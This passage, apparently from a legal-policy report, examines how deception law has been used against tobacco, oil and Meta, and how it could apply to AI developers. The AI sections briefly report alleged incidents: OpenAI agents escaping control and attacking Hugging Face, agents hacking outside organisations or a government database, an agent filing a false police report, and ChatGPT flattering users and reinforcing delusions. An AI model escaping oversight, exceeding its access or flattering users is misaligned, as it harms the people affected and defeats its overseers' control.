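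Fraud is harder to prove and requires something close to disinformation. Someone who sues for fraud normally has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and meant people to rely on it. The victim must also have reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. The FTC's test requires none of this, so it also covers misinformation.

Different people can sue under different laws:

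| Law | Who can sue | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The FTC only | The three conditions above |
| State consumer protection laws | State attorneys general and, in most states, consumers | Usually something similar, though some states also require knowledge, and consumers normally have to show a loss |
| Common-law fraud | The person deceived | Knowledge or recklessness, intent, reliance and loss |
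| Federal racketeering law | The Justice Department, or anyone whose business or property suffered | A pattern of crimes, such as fraud by post, committed through an organised group |
| New York's Martin Act | The state attorney general | A misleading statement that matters to investors, even without intent or reliance |

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can if the company breaks an earlier order. That is how it obtained a $5bn penalty from Facebook in 2019. States often have more freedom to fine first offenders. New Mexico can seek up to $5,000 for each wilful violation of its Unfair Practices Act, but it has to prove that the company knew, or should have known, that its statement was misleading.

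### United States v. Philip Morris

In September 1999 the US Justice Department sued the main cigarette companies and two of their industry bodies. It wanted them to repay what the government had spent on sick smokers, but Judge Gladys Kessler dismissed that part of the case the next year. That left a racketeering claim under a 1970 law that Congress had written mainly to fight organised crime.

The government had to prove that the companies had worked together as an "enterprise" and had used it to commit a pattern of crimes, meaning at least two within ten years. The crimes were mail and wire fraud, which means using the post, telephone or broadcasting to carry out a scheme to deceive people for money. The government traced the enterprise back to the executives' meeting at the Plaza Hotel in 1953. It listed nearly 150 crimes, many of them advertisements and press statements.

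This theory suited a half-century campaign of doubt because it allowed the government to present the "Frank Statement", the research grants and the testimony to Congress as parts of one scheme. The government had to prove intent, but it did not have to find a smoker who had believed a particular advertisement.

The trial lasted about nine months, and Kessler issued her decision of more than 1,600 pages in August 2006. She found that the companies had falsely denied that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive. They had also denied controlling the nicotine in cigarettes, although they designed them to deliver enough to keep people addicted. They had promoted "light" brands as less harmful while knowing they were not, disputed the danger of second-hand smoke, and denied marketing to teenagers. She also found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents.

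The companies appealed, arguing that the First Amendment protected their part in a public debate and that a corporation could not intend to deceive anyone unless a particular person in it did. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld nearly all of Kessler's decision. The court held that the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and that Kessler could infer the executives' intent from what they and their companies knew. In 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

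### Why the companies kept their profits

The Justice Department had asked for $280bn, its estimate of what the companies had earned from people who became addicted when young. The appeals court ruled this out by two votes to one in 2005, during the trial. The racketeering law lets a judge "prevent and restrain" violations, and the majority read this as covering only future conduct. The government replied that losing $280bn would deter the companies from offending again. The majority thought accepting this argument would remove the limit altogether, since almost any punishment deters somebody.

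The ruling greatly reduced what the companies could lose and weakened the government's other demands. In June 2005 the Justice Department angered public health groups by cutting its request for a quit-smoking programme from $130bn to $10bn. Six of the groups, including the American Cancer Society and the Tobacco-Free Kids Action Fund, got Kessler's permission to join the case and argue for stronger remedies. She decided she could not order the programme at all, because it would repair past harm rather than prevent new fraud.

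She banned the words "light" and "low tar", extended the companies' duty to put their documents online, and ordered them to publish corrective statements.

One company, the smaller manufacturer Liggett, avoided the order. It had admitted in 1997 that smoking causes disease and is addictive, and Kessler thought it unlikely to deceive the public again. Liggett made the admission as part of a deal to settle other lawsuits, but this is still a rare case of a court treating a company better because it had stopped denying the truth.

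### The corrective statements

Kessler ordered the statements in 2006, but the first ones did not appear until November 2017. The companies spent much of that time disputing the wording. Kessler had approved an introduction saying that they had "deliberately deceived the American public". In 2015 the appeals court rejected the introduction because it described past misconduct rather than preventing more of it, the same reasoning that had spared the companies from paying $280bn.

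The final version says that a federal court ordered the companies to make the statement, then gives facts about smoking. One reads "Smoking kills, on average, 1,200 Americans. Every day." The statements ran in newspapers and on the main television networks, and later on company websites and cigarette packs. Signs in shops took even longer, because the appeals court wanted Kessler to consider the effect on shopkeepers. The health groups remained in the case and helped negotiate an agreement in 2022. Signs went up in about 200,000 shops in 2023, 17 years after the original order.

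Onyema Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues used a 2018 national survey in which about 41% of American adults, and about half of smokers, said they had seen the statements. Young adults and people with less education were less likely to have seen them. This is a serious gap, because people tend to start smoking young and smoking is more common among the less educated.

Other researchers tested drafts of the statements and found that the drafts could correct some false beliefs in the short term. Later surveys found that smokers who had seen the published statements were more likely to want to quit. But smokers who already wanted to quit may have been more likely to notice the statements, so this is weak evidence that the statements changed anyone's behaviour.

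The appeals court may also have removed the most useful part of the statements when it rejected the introduction, which said that the companies had lied. Corrections tend to work better with an explanation, and without this one the statements mostly repeated information that had been in health warnings for decades. They were also cheap for Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, which set aside about $31m for them in 2014.

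### New York's case against ExxonMobil

New York's attorney general began investigating ExxonMobil in 2015, after journalists reported on the company's early climate research. The state sued in October 2018, accusing the company of misleading investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. It did not accuse ExxonMobil of lying about whether people were warming the planet.

ExxonMobil had told investors that its planning included a "proxy cost" of carbon, which would rise as high as $80 a tonne by 2040 in developed countries. The state said the company used lower figures, or none, when it assessed many of its projects. According to the state, this made those projects look safer than they were, inflated the share price and cost shareholders as much as $1.6bn.

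Justice Barry Ostrager rejected the case in December 2019, after a trial of about three weeks. He accepted ExxonMobil's explanation that it used the proxy cost to forecast the world's demand for oil and gas, and a different figure to estimate what a particular project's emissions might cost the company. He found nothing in the company's reports that would have misled a reasonable investor about these figures, and no investor testified to having been misled.

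The state had dropped its fraud claims at the end of the trial, leaving only claims under the Martin Act and a similar law, which did not require it to prove intent. It still lost because it failed to show that the statements were misleading or that they mattered to investors.

Ostrager wrote that this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that he did not mean to absolve ExxonMobil of responsibility for contributing to climate change. We can therefore learn little from the result about the advertisements that Supran and Oreskes studied. Investigators had obtained millions of pages of company documents, but the state chose a technical claim about accounting, to which the best-known of the company's old climate papers were mostly irrelevant.

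### The other climate suits

Massachusetts sued ExxonMobil in October 2019, as the New York trial was beginning. It accused the company of deceiving consumers as well as investors, partly through advertisements that made its products seem good for the environment. Minnesota, Connecticut, Vermont, California, Maine and other states have since brought deception suits against oil companies, as have several cities and counties.

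By the end of 2025 none of these suits had reached trial. The companies spent years trying to move them to federal court, where they expected to do better, but they mostly failed. They then argued that the suits were really about emissions, which cross state borders, so state law could not apply. The states replied that they were suing over what the companies said.

Judges have disagreed about whether federal law blocks local governments from suing oil companies over the effects of worldwide emissions. Hawaii's highest court let Honolulu's suit continue, and in January 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to intervene. Judges in New Jersey and elsewhere dismissed similar cases. In early 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute over this question between oil companies and Boulder County, Colorado. A ruling for the companies could end many claims for the cost of floods and fires. Suits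 that seek only fines for deceptive advertising might survive, because a court can decide whether an advertisement misled people without deciding who caused a flood.

Deception suits have a different weakness, which a judge identified in January 2025 when dismissing New York City's case against three oil companies and their trade association. The city had argued that its residents knew fossil fuels caused climate change and cared about it when they shopped, but also that the companies had deceived these same residents by not mentioning it. The judge held that these claims contradicted each other. Informing the public may therefore make it harder to prove that a reasonable consumer is still being misled, though a state can sue over older statements if the time limit has not passed.

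Campaigners did much of the early work for these suits. In 2012 the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Climate Accountability Institute, two American research and campaign groups, brought lawyers and scientists together in La Jolla, California, to discuss what they could learn from the tobacco cases, including how to obtain company documents. Lawyers at EarthRights International, a non-profit, helped bring the Boulder case. This involvement had a drawback, because ExxonMobil cited the La Jolla meeting as evidence that the investigations were political.

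### Meta and child safety in New Mexico

New Mexico was more successful against Meta. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued in 2023, accusing the company of exposing children to sexual predators and misleading the public about the danger. American law largely protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, so the state focused on the design of Meta's platforms and its statements about safety, as TechRepublic's *Meta Hit With $375 Million Verdict in New Mexico Child Safety Case* (2026) explains.

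New Mexico investigators set up accounts posing as children, then recorded the sexual approaches they received and how Meta responded. At the trial, which began in February 2026, the jury also saw internal research and correspondence and heard from former employees. Jurors compared this evidence with public statements by Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and Meta's head of safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*. This was an internal-external comparison made by jurors rather than by researchers coding documents.

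Meta replied that it disclosed the risks and worked hard to remove harmful material, but could not catch all of it. It accused the state of cherry-picking documents. On 24 March the jury found that the company had wilfully broken the law by deceiving the public and by taking unfair advantage of children's inexperience.

The size of the penalty depended on how the jury counted. Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability*, report that the state proposed one violation of each kind for every teenage user in New Mexico, of whom there were 208,700 on average. At $5,000 a violation, that would have come to almost $2.1bn. The jury settled on 37,500 violations of each kind:

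37,500 × 2 × $5,000 = $375m

One juror said that the jury had compromised on how many teenagers the platforms had affected, and that she thought each child was worth the maximum amount. The jury therefore lowered the number of teenagers it counted but kept the maximum amount for each one.

In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567m, which Torrez said would go towards young people's mental health and education about social media, according to KUNM's *New Mexico Attorney General says Meta ruling should prompt action by lawmakers* (2026). That raised the total to $942m. Meta made a profit of about $60bn in 2025, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), so the total equals roughly six days of profit.

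Advocacy groups contributed less evidence to this case than the state's investigators and Meta's former employees did. They mainly kept attention on the issue. ParentsSOS, a coalition of families who blame social media for their children's deaths, called the verdict a "watershed moment", and the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, pointed reporters to the whistleblowers and unsealed documents.

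### Meta and privacy in New Mexico

New Mexico's other case began earlier, in 2021, and grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The state accused Facebook of misleading people about who could see their data and about how the company dealt with hate speech and misinformation.

On 25 September 2026 the jury found that Meta had wilfully broken the law 43,899,720 times. It had considered 29 statements and found 26 of them misleading. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026) explains that the jurors multiplied the number of misleading statements by the number of people in the state who might have seen them. That is about 1.7 million people per statement, in a state with 2.1 million residents and 1.4 million active Facebook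 users.

Reports differ on what the jury decided about content moderation. *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for over 43 million violations* (Associated Press, 2026) says the state failed to prove Facebook had made false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID. But *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury found wilful violations in all five categories of statement, including misinformation and hate speech.

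The signed judgment supports the second account. It covers 26 statements made between 2010 and 2021 about data practices, misinformation, hate speech and whether Facebook enforced its rules equally, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). The Associated Press was probably describing some or all of the three statements on which the state lost. So Meta won on particular claims about harmful content, but not on the subject as a whole.

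Meta would have owed about $219.5bn at the maximum of $5,000 per violation. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew held that the violations justified this sum, then reduced it to $25bn, or about $570 per violation. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) summarises the reasons. Facebook had continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. It had also promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but did so for only two apps out of thousands. In a private email about a change to privacy settings, Zuckerberg had written that users should get a chance to change them, "but obviously don't encourage it".

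### Whether the $25bn penalty will survive

Meta says it is confident of winning on appeal. Its best argument is probably that the state did not prove the statements misled 1.7 million people. The state never showed that any particular New Mexican had seen the statements, relied on them or been harmed by them. A deception law may not require it to, but showing that a statement was likely to mislead people does not establish how many it misled.

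The possible penalty varies enormously with the unit:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement | 26 | $130,000 |
| Each active Facebook user in the state | 1.4 million | $7bn |
| Each statement for each person who might have seen it | 43.9 million | $219.5bn |

The first method would make the law almost useless against a large company, because a false statement would cost the same whether ten people or ten million heard it. Under the last method, Meta would pay repeatedly for the same person. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, asked Knauth and Jones how many times one company could dupe a single person. It could happen more than once, since someone can believe a false promise about privacy and another about hate speech, but Meta is unlikely to have duped most of the state's residents 26 times each.

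Meta also argues that the sum violates the constitutional bans on excessive fines and unfair procedure. It had asked the judge for no more than $3.45bn, while the state wanted between $35bn and $40bn. The $25bn comes to almost $12,000 per New Mexico resident, though nobody has measured the harm. However, Daryl Lim, a law professor at Penn State, points out that the size of a penalty does not by itself make it unlawful when the legislature has set the amount for each violation.

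An appeal could take three or four years, according to Torrez. The judgment grows by 15%, or $3.75bn, a year, so Meta may not benefit from delay as companies usually do. If it lost completely after four years, it would owe about $40bn. Even if it discounted future money at 10% a year, it would have been better off paying at once. The judge has yet to decide whether to order changes to Meta's conduct, such as the independent monitor that the state wants.

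MPR News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported that Meta's shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement. For a company worth nearly $1.5tn, that is a gain of almost $30bn, more than the penalty. Investors may have expected a larger fine or thought that the appeal would succeed. Meta was also due to report its quarterly results that afternoon, so the rise may have had little to do with the ruling. The rise is a problem for the state's lawyers, who had argued that Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price, but it does not show that $25bn is too small to matter.

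### The multistate settlement

The states' investigation of Meta after Frances Haugen's disclosures led to lawsuits. California, Colorado and 27 other states sued the company together in federal court in 2023, and others sued separately. They said Meta designed its platforms to addict children, knew this was harming them and misled the public about it.

The federal trial opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories on 26 August, in the trial's second week. New Mexico did not join the settlement because it had its own case.

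Published figures for the settlement vary. Times Republican's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives a maximum of $18bn, while Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives $17.1bn. Stanciuc's *Meta settles 29-state youth case for up to $16.68bn* (2026) cites court papers that give a maximum of $16.68bn for the child safety claims. Adding $459m from a separate privacy settlement brings the total to the $17.1bn given by Illinois.

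Gioino (2026) reports in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* that Meta is guaranteed to pay $12.1bn but will hold back a further $5.3bn unless TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms. This condition protects Meta from losing teenagers to rivals with no time limits and gives the states a financial reason to pursue those rivals.

The settlement limits children to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, with compulsory pauses. Meta has to block their access at night, stop sending them notifications during school hours and hide "like" counts from them. For five years, an independent auditor will check whether the company is making the changes and whether they work. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called these terms "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order" in *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms*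 (2026).

Weiser had an interest in praising the deal, but the comparison with tobacco supports him. Kessler could not make the cigarette companies pay for a programme to help smokers, whereas a company that settles can agree to almost anything. However, the changes the two attorneys general announced do not include a corrective statement. They deal with the harm to children more directly than with what Meta told their parents.

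In return for the $459m, 46 states and two territories gave up their claims against Meta over Cambridge Analytica. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, points out that the states gave up even claims based on facts that nobody has discovered yet. Two months later New Mexico alone won $25bn, 54 times as much, over the same scandal. If that sum survives on appeal, the other states settled for too little, though they may have been wise to settle if the court cuts it to a small fraction.

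### Delay, penalties and documents

| Case | Lawsuit | Outcome | Payment | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Philip Morris | 1999 | Government won in 2006; first corrective statements in 2017 | No past profits | Companies had to keep putting their records online |
| New York v. ExxonMobil | 2018 | State lost in 2019 | None | State obtained millions of pages; some became trial evidence |
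| New Mexico v. Meta, child safety | 2023 | State won in March 2026 | $942m, before appeals | Internal research and messages shown at trial |
| New Mexico v. Meta, privacy | 2021 | State won in September 2026 | $25bn, before appeals | Private emails quoted in the judgment |
| Multistate case against Meta | 2023 | Settled in August 2026 | Up to about $17bn or $18bn | Settlement ended the trial before Zuckerberg testified |

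The cases against Meta moved faster than the tobacco case, especially when measured from the companies' statements. Kessler ruled 52 years after the "Frank Statement", while the earliest of Meta's 26 statements was 16 years old when Mathew set the penalty. Investigators had whistleblowers and internal messages, and state consumer law did not require them to prove a criminal enterprise. But Meta has not yet finished appealing, and the tobacco companies gained many of their years of delay after the verdict.

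It is much harder to say whether any of these penalties exceeded what the company gained. Hong (2026), in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*, calculates that the multistate settlement is about 1.2% of Meta's market value. Spread over ten years, it would cost about $1.7bn a year, or 3% of the company's 2025 profit. The $25bn penalty is heavier, equal to about five months of that profit.

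These comparisons show what Meta can afford, but not how much it earned by misleading people. Many teenagers would have joined Instagram whatever its executives said about safety. The deterrence condition depends on how much more a company gains by being believed, and none of the rulings against Meta estimated that. The Justice Department's $280bn figure for the tobacco companies came closer to measuring this gain, but it also included money from sales they would have made honestly, and the court refused to consider it.

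Settlements can also reduce what the public learns. Before Meta settled, Zuckerberg was due to testify in Oakland, where lawyers for the states would have questioned him in open court about the company's internal research. According to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, the judge approved the deal on the day the states announced it, although she raised concerns about how Meta was handling claims that documents were confidential communications with its lawyers. Minnesota's settlement with the tobacco companies, by contrast, included public access to their documents. Individuals and school districts are still suing Meta, so more of its records may become public.

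## Applying deception law to AI companies

Consumer protection laws like the one New Mexico used against Meta also apply to AI developers, because they cover almost anyone who sells to the public. Regulators have so far used such laws mainly against companies that exaggerated what their software could do. Since June 2026, at least ten American states have also sued OpenAI over its statements about safety, but no court has yet ruled on whether those statements were deceptive.

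### AI-washing

AI-washing means exaggerating what a product's AI can do, or claiming that a product uses AI when it does not. The FTC brought 13 such cases between 2024 and May 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses.

In the thirteenth case, CMG Media and two smaller marketing firms sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening". They said that an AI tool would pick up relevant conversations from people's smart devices and use them to target advertisements, and that those people had agreed to this. According to the FTC, the firms had no such tool and instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. Under the proposed settlement, the three firms will pay a total of $930,000.

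Claims about a product's accuracy are easy to test. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC cited a test in which it was 53% accurate. The FTC's case against Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, came closest to involving a safety claim. The FTC said that Evolv had exaggerated what its scanners could detect, and that one had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. In a 2024 settlement, Evolv agreed to stop making such claims without evidence and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

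The FTC also expects advertisers to have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before they make it, so it can win a case by showing that a company lacked such evidence, without proving the claim false. DLA Piper notes that several of the recent AI-washing cases were of this kind. The rule could be useful against safety claims, since a critic may find it easier to show that a company never ran the right test than that its model is dangerous.

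But the penalties are small. Without a settlement, the FTC would have had to win an order against the "Active Listening" firms and then bring a second case in federal court to get any money. The agency has also become more cautious about holding AI companies responsible for what their customers do. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and criticised the broad legal theory behind that order.

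### Tesla's "Autopilot"

In 2022 the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names of its driver-assistance software. The case concerned what those names implied about safety. Tesla called the software "Autopilot" and sold a more capable version as "Full Self-Driving Capability". The software can steer and brake, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

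Tesla replied that it told drivers to stay attentive, that the department had known about the names for years, and that the case violated its right to free speech. After a hearing in 2025, an administrative judge found the marketing misleading and recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. That December the department accepted the finding, but it put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to stop using "Autopilot" to avoid the sales suspension. Tesla dropped the word from its Californian marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced it would not suspend Tesla's licences. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of the other product, "Full Self-Driving".

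The case shows that a brand name can count as a factual claim, and that warnings elsewhere may not correct it. It was a weak deterrent because Tesla had used the name for about a decade, the case took more than three years, and the company paid no fine.

The Autopilot case may also be a poor guide to words such as "safe" and "aligned" in AI marketing. The judge could compare the name "Autopilot" with how much attention the car needs from its driver, but there is no equally clear standard for how a generally "aligned" model behaves.

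### Rules written for AI

California's SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers, bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500m in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it.

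The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes a groundless reassurance has acted in good faith but not reasonably. A developer that relied on a careful test that later proved flawed would probably be protected.

Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1m per violation, and the penalty clause mentions only large developers. Like Cruise's fine, a single penalty of that size is too small to deter a company from making a misleading claim that is valuable to it. The law may do more by making developers publish frameworks that outsiders can compare with what the developers actually do.

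The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, tried this in February 2026. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said it meant the requirement to cover only models that could also work alone for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws".

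An ambiguous safety framework makes it harder to prove that the company breached it and easier for the company to defend a mistaken statement about compliance as reasonable. An attorney general would therefore have a stronger case against a developer with a precise framework, which gives developers a reason to write vague ones.

New York and the European Union have comparable rules:

| Law | What it forbids | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
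|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | $1m per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | False statements by large developers about the safety matters the act covers | $1m, then $3m for later violations | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when it asks | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |
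| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading consumers about any product | Varies by country; at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected, in coordinated cross-border cases | National authorities |

The AI Act's fine applies to misleading answers given to regulators and doesn't cover misleading advertisements to the public. According to Euronews reporting summarised by the site Bot Mutiny, the Commission's AI Office has sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations, though lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

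### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as trustworthy, reliable and safe when it was none of these. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit makes ten legal claims, including fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

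Florida's strongest examples are advertisements that showed people using ChatGPT to manage their health or run a 2,000-acre farm. The state says that these did not disclose that the chatbot makes mistakes, an omission that could easily matter to a buyer. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is a weaker example, because it is hard to see how anyone could disprove it. The state also cites a study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news contained errors, but that figure is not ChatGPT's error rate, because the study covered several companies' products.

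Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states say that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable, that the chatbot can reinforce delusions or encourage self-harm, and that the company did not adequately disclose these risks. Some states also want courts to restrict self-improving models until someone can show that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and said it would work with the states on industry-wide rules.

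California's suit, filed in November, focuses more on what OpenAI said about its own work. Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and putting the public at risk. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) says that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Yet in July hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

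The state also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it broke its internal policies. The state says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

None of this has been through a trial, but a court could settle much of it from records, including whether anyone was monitoring the tests. It would be harder to prove that OpenAI's statements were deceptive. An escape shows that its controls failed, but the company may have honestly described controls it believed would work. The case would be much stronger if OpenAI repeated its assurances after learning of earlier escapes. The two employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before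 the attack could therefore be important witnesses.

The title page of California's complaint lists the state's general unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1m under SB 53. But the total can become very large if a court counts every person whom a statement might have misled, as the $25bn judgment against Meta in New Mexico showed.

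### The FTC investigates

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law.

In *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) reports for Axios that the demands run to 50 pages for each company. They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. An investigator would need the marketing materials and incident records to compare a company's public claims with its internal knowledge. The agency may therefore be able to make the same kind of comparison for AI that Supran and Oreskes made for oil, and it has the power to compel documents.

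On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It had also warned investors that it would probably keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thinks the FTC's conduct appears to confirm this, though the agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena is a request for evidence, and the FTC has not accused either company of deceiving anyone.

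### A suit built on the companies' own warnings

On 12 November 2026 four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to block the companies from developing AI models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from building or releasing more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from researching such systems on their own.

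The groups rely on the same unfair competition law as the state, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices as well as fraudulent ones. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
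- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

They also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning roughly something that endangers or obstructs a whole community.

In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI quote the companies' warnings of catastrophe and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Deception is not their central claim. They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Mark Zuckerberg's remarks about keeping control of superintelligence.

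Some of these quotations are better evidence than others. In 2015 Altman said AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime, which sounds at least partly like a joke. Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" in 2014, before he helped to found any AI developer. The most useful quotation for the groups may be Anthropic's warning in its share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies draft prospectuses carefully because investors can sue if they are misleading.

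A judge would still have to find that the companies are acting unlawfully now, which a forecast of future danger does not establish. The groups therefore also list recent incidents, such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and another sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

Campaigners who use this law must also show that they have lost money or property. California's highest court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation may qualify if it diverted staff time to countering the practice. Private plaintiffs can't collect penalties under the law, so the groups are asking only for a court order.

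The state accuses OpenAI of false reassurance, while the campaigners say its warnings are true. Both could be right, because the warnings are about AI in general and the reassurances are about OpenAI's own controls. According to Bot Mutiny, CBS News also reported a separate lawsuit that accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. A company that takes its own warnings seriously may therefore be sued both for continuing development and for coordinating a slowdown with its rivals.

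### Puffery

Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) argue in effect that slogans such as "Helpfulness is one of Claude's most important traits" are puffery. *Public Comment re*, their submission to the FTC from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, contrasts these slogans with earlier deception cases, in which a company had hidden a fee or had claimed without a scientific study that its product prevented disease. They write that no controlled trial could confirm a general promise of helpfulness or safety.

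They are right about many slogans, but a controlled trial is too strict a test. No trial could establish whether a company monitored its experiments, yet a claim that it did is plainly factual. A more useful test is whether anyone could say what would make the statement false.

| Statement | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is core to our mission" | Puffery | No particular event would disprove it |
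| "We trained our model to be safe" | Arguable | It describes an aim, but buyers may take it as a description of the product |
| "Our model is the most aligned in the world" | Probably puffery on its own | There is no agreed measure |
| "We monitor our experiments constantly" | Factual claim | Records can contradict it |
| "Our model broke the rules in 0% of tests" | Factual claim | Test results can contradict it |

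Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In 2000 a US federal appeals court considered the pizza chain Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." to be puffery on its own, but factual when the company ran it beside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with a rival's. Papa John's still won because the rival had not proved that the claim affected what people bought. By the same reasoning, an AI company that puts "most aligned" next to a test result may turn the slogan into a claim about that result.

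The puffery rule protects vague claims, so stricter enforcement of deception law could make companies less informative, as fact-checking did with the Italian politicians. Laws that require specific disclosures are a better remedy than prosecuting slogans.

### Predictions

A prediction that a future system will be safe can mislead people about the present, even though nobody can prove today that the system will be unsafe. The US Supreme Court explained how in a 2015 case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know, for instance that the company's own lawyers disagreed.

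The ruling concerned share offerings, and courts may not apply it the same way to consumer advertisements. Still, it suggests that an AI company could mislead people by saying "we believe our next model will be safe" after its safety team had advised the opposite, or when nobody had tested the model.

This approach doesn't cover an executive who has looked at the evidence and is simply more optimistic than the critics. It shouldn't, because the executive may be right on questions such as whether superintelligence will be controllable.

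### Free speech

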